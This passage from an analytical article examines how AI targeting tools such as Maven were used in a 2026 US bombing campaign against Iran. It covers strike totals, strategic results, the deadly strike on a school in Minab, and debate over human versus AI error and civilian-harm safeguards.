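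Gen. Caine counted 4,000 or more targets that planners had not listed in advance, and AI had the best chance of raising the number of targets hit in this group. A missile launcher, unlike a factory, may drive away within the hour, so saving 20 minutes can decide whether US forces hit it. Manson said that language models do not find such targets but speed up the steps that lead to a decision. Even if AI made all the strikes in this group possible, more than two thirds of the campaign's targets came from lists that planners had made beforehand.

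In a total, a radar antenna and a missile factory also count as one target each. The White House breakdown reported by Klare includes more than 2,000 command posts and similar sites, 1,500 air-defence targets and 1,450 industrial ones. Those three groups make up less than 40 percent of the 13,000 targets.

### The comparison with 2003

Three days into the war, Cooper said its first 24 hours had been "nearly double the scale" of the "shock and awe" strikes that opened the 2003 invasion of Iraq. He did not say whether he was counting targets, bombs or flights. If he meant targets, the 2003 figure would be a little over 500.

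The comparison suggests that American forces could bomb more in a day in 2026 than in 2003. It can't show how much of the difference came from AI, because the two forces differed in many other ways. By 2026 a larger share of American bombs had satellite or laser guidance, so one aircraft could hit several targets in a flight. In 2003 commanders were also supporting a ground invasion, and they spared much of the infrastructure they expected to need afterwards.

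Staff numbers are a better test of software. Using Maven, an Army corps did with 20 people what had taken 2,000 in 2003, a large saving even if the two jobs were not identical. But needing fewer staff allows more strikes only if a shortage of staff was limiting them.

The Iraq war also shows how little the first day of a war can settle. US forces took Baghdad within three weeks, then fought in the country for more than eight years. In a *Newsweek* analysis, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, O'Connor (2026) also lists Korea, Vietnam and Afghanistan as wars in which overwhelming American firepower did not bring a decisive result.

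### What the bombing achieved

Cooper, the CENTCOM commander, said that US forces had met their objectives in less than 40 days by degrading Iran's ability to project power outside its borders. In May he told the House in writing that the campaign had damaged or destroyed over 85 percent of the industry that supplies Iran with ballistic missiles, drones and naval vessels, according to NTD's *CENTCOM Commander Says Reports Iran Has Regained Access to Missile Sites* (2026).

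That is a great deal of damage if the figure is right, but "damaged or destroyed" can cover anything from a broken roof to total destruction. Estimates from the air are also uncertain. After the American strikes on Iran in June 2025, a senior Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) official called an early assessment "low confidence" because nobody had been able to inspect the sites, according to the Washington Examiner's *Iran deja vu*. Wrecking a factory also doesn't eliminate the missiles it has already delivered. Cooper himself told senators on 14 May that Iran could still strike its neighbours, though he described its capability as moderate or small (Air Force Times' *Iran military threat is diminished but not eliminated, CENTCOM chief says* (2026)).

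President Trump's aims went further than Cooper's. According to *Has Trump achieved his goals in the war with Iran?* (Sullivan, 2026), they included destroying Iran's ballistic missile capabilities and ensuring it could never have a nuclear weapon. Central Command could therefore meet its objectives while the president's remained unmet.

American leaders also kept changing their minds about how much was left to bomb. On 11 March, the day of Cooper's briefing on AI, Trump told Axios (2026) that there was "practically nothing left to target", though about half of the campaign's strikes were still to come. Military Times (2026) reported that in May he said US forces had hit roughly 70 percent of their targets and could finish the rest in two weeks. If the 13,000 were 70 percent, about 5,600 remained. Later that month the Pentagon drew up a new list that included underground sites and scattered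 mobile launchers, most of them harder to find than the earlier targets, according to EurAsian Times' *U.S. Draws Up New Iran "Hit List"* (2026).

In July, after the ceasefire collapsed, US forces bombed the area around the Strait of Hormuz for two weeks. Cooper then advised Washington to stop. He said the strikes had significantly reduced Iran's ability to attack ships and that the designated targets were "mostly exhausted", according to Axios' *Top U.S. military commander in Middle East advised halting Hormuz bombing* (2026). The Axios report is about the campaign around the strait, though O'Connor applies the remark to targets in Iran as a whole. Cooper's advice left open a return to major combat operations elsewhere.

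Weapons were also running short. Caine was worried about stocks of air-defence interceptors, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump hits pause on Iran war, amid reports of depleted US munitions*. Ynet's *US faces 4-year missile rebuild as Iran nuclear sites remain possible targets* (2026) also reports shortages of Tomahawks and JASSMs, two of the main American cruise missiles. Faster targeting can't relieve these shortages and may bring them on sooner.

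By 2 September the pause had ended and the two sides were attacking each other again, according to *Trump aides, fearing a midterm rout, push to keep Iran war 'quiet'* (Bose, Pamuk and Slattery, 2026). In late November, O'Connor described the strait as effectively blockaded, with Iran firing at the few tankers that tried to pass.

Iran can keep ships away with a small part of its former arsenal, because the risk of an occasional hit is enough to deter shipowners. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Iran began with 10,000 drones and lost 90 percent of them. The remaining 1,000 would last 83 days without new production if Iran launched a dozen a day, about the rate at which US forces were intercepting drones over the strait in early December.

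### Did leaders confuse speed with victory?

Steven Feldstein, a former deputy assistant secretary of state now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that the military mainly uses AI targeting systems to produce as many potential targets as possible. The systems do not assess whether more and faster strikes lead to strategic success. In his view, leaders have "conflated speed/scale with military victory" and were then surprised by the result in Iran.

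*The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* (Arquilla, 2026) also argues that strategic air power failed again in Iran, even with AI's help. Jon Bateman, a former Pentagon official who interviewed Manson for Carnegie, compared strike totals with the body counts of earlier wars, which the Pentagon had also taken as a sign that it was winning. Manson answered that people have to choose what job to give AI, and that if they ask only for more targets, they will get them but may still misjudge the enemy's will to fight.

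Events since April support Feldstein on the main point. US forces struck 13,000 targets at great speed, but Iran was still attacking ships nine months after the war began. It is harder to know what leaders believed. Officials publicized the strike totals, but they could have done so without believing that the totals would decide the war. In July Cooper recommended stopping when further strikes would achieve little, which suggests that he, at least, did not believe this.

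Feldstein also criticizes leaders more than software. The former officials in O'Connor's article say the systems largely did what people had programmed them to do, although its title blames AI for betraying the war.

Speed could still have helped without deciding the outcome. When US forces destroyed a launcher an hour earlier, it could not fire during that hour, and some soldiers and civilians may be alive as a result. Central Command does not appear to have published figures showing how often this happened.

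### The school in Minab

The worst known American mistake of the war came on its first morning, when missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Teachers were sending the children home because the war had begun, and many parents had received half an hour's notice or less. A surviving teacher said the first explosion came at about 11:16 and the second less than a minute later. According to a Red Crescent doctor, the principal had moved a group of pupils to the prayer room for safety, and the second missile hit that area too. Airwars (2026), which documents civilian casualties, includes these accounts in its records.

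Early reports put the number of dead at 168 or more, and Klare puts it at over 170. On 9 April the county prosecutor lowered the official toll to 156: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a six-month-old fetus. Airwars has identified 157 victims by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or under. The two later counts are probably more reliable than the early ones, because they are much more detailed and nearly agree. Many reports call the building a girls' school, but 73 of the 120 pupils in the prosecutor's count were boys.

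At least one American Tomahawk hit the cluster of buildings that included the school, according to an analysis of images in The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*. Trump suggested on 9 March that Iran might have Tomahawks too, but no US official offered evidence. By June the United States had acknowledged only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a nearby Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps base.

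The school stood less than 100 yards from a Guard naval installation and had once been inside its perimeter. A wall went up between the two sometime between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images cited in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026). According to the Washington Examiner's summary, the *New York Times* reported that the strike used coordinates from the DIA, which still treated the school as part of the base. The school had a website by then, and the DIA's information was at least ten years old.

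The Pentagon opened an inquiry in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which draws on CNN. An unnamed US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site had been hit. Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that lawmakers demanded the findings on 13 July. In October the Pentagon was planning to withhold the report until after the midterm elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026). The elections were on 3 November, and the Pentagon had not released the report by 26 November.

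### The dispute over AI's part

Officials blamed human error and thought new technology was an unlikely cause, but other accounts give AI a larger role. Klare describes a preliminary Central Command assessment that the site was on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision, though he also calls AI's role unclear. O'Connor writes that media reports have blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI.

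These explanations do not exclude each other. Someone at an intelligence agency may have failed to update a record, software may have copied the record onto a list, and an officer may have approved the list without checking it. The first failure would be human error, and the last could be over-reliance on AI. It is also possible that planners marked the building as a target before 2016 and AI only displayed it.

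Feldstein told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review what the systems give them. That is a serious worry with a moving launcher, but it fits Minab less well because the building had been in the same place for years. If an analyst needed half an hour to compare a target with recent images, checking 1,000 fixed targets would take 500 hours, about a week's work for 13 people. Even at four hours per target, 100 people could finish in a week. Shortage of time is a plausible explanation only if the school was among the hundreds of late additions, or if commanders assigned very few people to the checks.

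Feldstein also warns, perhaps more relevantly, that software now does so much of the work of combining intelligence that a single design flaw can have outsized effects. For example, a program that does not flag old records will pass on every outdated address in the database.

People have made comparable mistakes without AI. In 1988 the crew of the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. One case can't show whether AI makes such mistakes more or less common.

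### Checking before and after a strike

Cooper said that people always make the final decisions, which addresses the fear that a machine ordered the strikes, but those people can still be wrong. An officer who sees coordinates labelled as a Guard base has no reason to object, even if the label is wrong.

Brennan says analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendation. This is sensible, but doubt alone would not have saved the school. Analysts also need a source the software did not use, such as last month's satellite image or a public map, and enough time to check it.

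Larry Lewis, who advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, says that in his experience civilian casualties often came from "false assumptions that go unchallenged", and that AI that merely copies existing tasks can make the same errors faster. If one target in 1,000 is wrong, 13,000 strikes include 13 wrong targets. If a tool doubles the number of strikes, the error rate has to halve to keep the number of wrong targets the same.

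Lewis told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that no one checks the answer later, not whether a person or a machine decides. Without such checks, a military can't tell whether its tools are making things better or worse. A quick review after Minab could have led staff to search, before the next wave of strikes, for other buildings that had once belonged to Guard bases. It is not publicly known whether Central Command did this.

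He also said that militaries rarely ask for AI features that prevent civilian harm, so they don't get them. One such feature could compare every proposed target with public maps and websites and flag possible schools and hospitals. If it flagged 5 percent of 13,000 targets, analysts would have 650 to examine, which would take 325 hours at half an hour each. Most of the flags might be false alarms, but that is a small amount of work for a campaign of that size.

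There is little sign so far that AI targeting has made American strikes safer for civilians. *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for Airwars (Shabibi, 2026), found no evidence that Maven's early use in Somalia, from December 2017, reduced civilian harm, and reported that harm increased. The increase may have other causes, since the Trump administration had loosened its rules for strikes there earlier that year.

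Shabibi also describes a 2019 case in Syria in which AI's role is clearer. During the raid on the Islamic State's leader, Maven's software detected a vehicle that American personnel had missed, but it could not identify the people inside. The ground commander called in an attack on the vehicle. The attack killed two men, and a third lost an arm. The survivor said that they were farm workers on their way home, but the US military rejected his claim.
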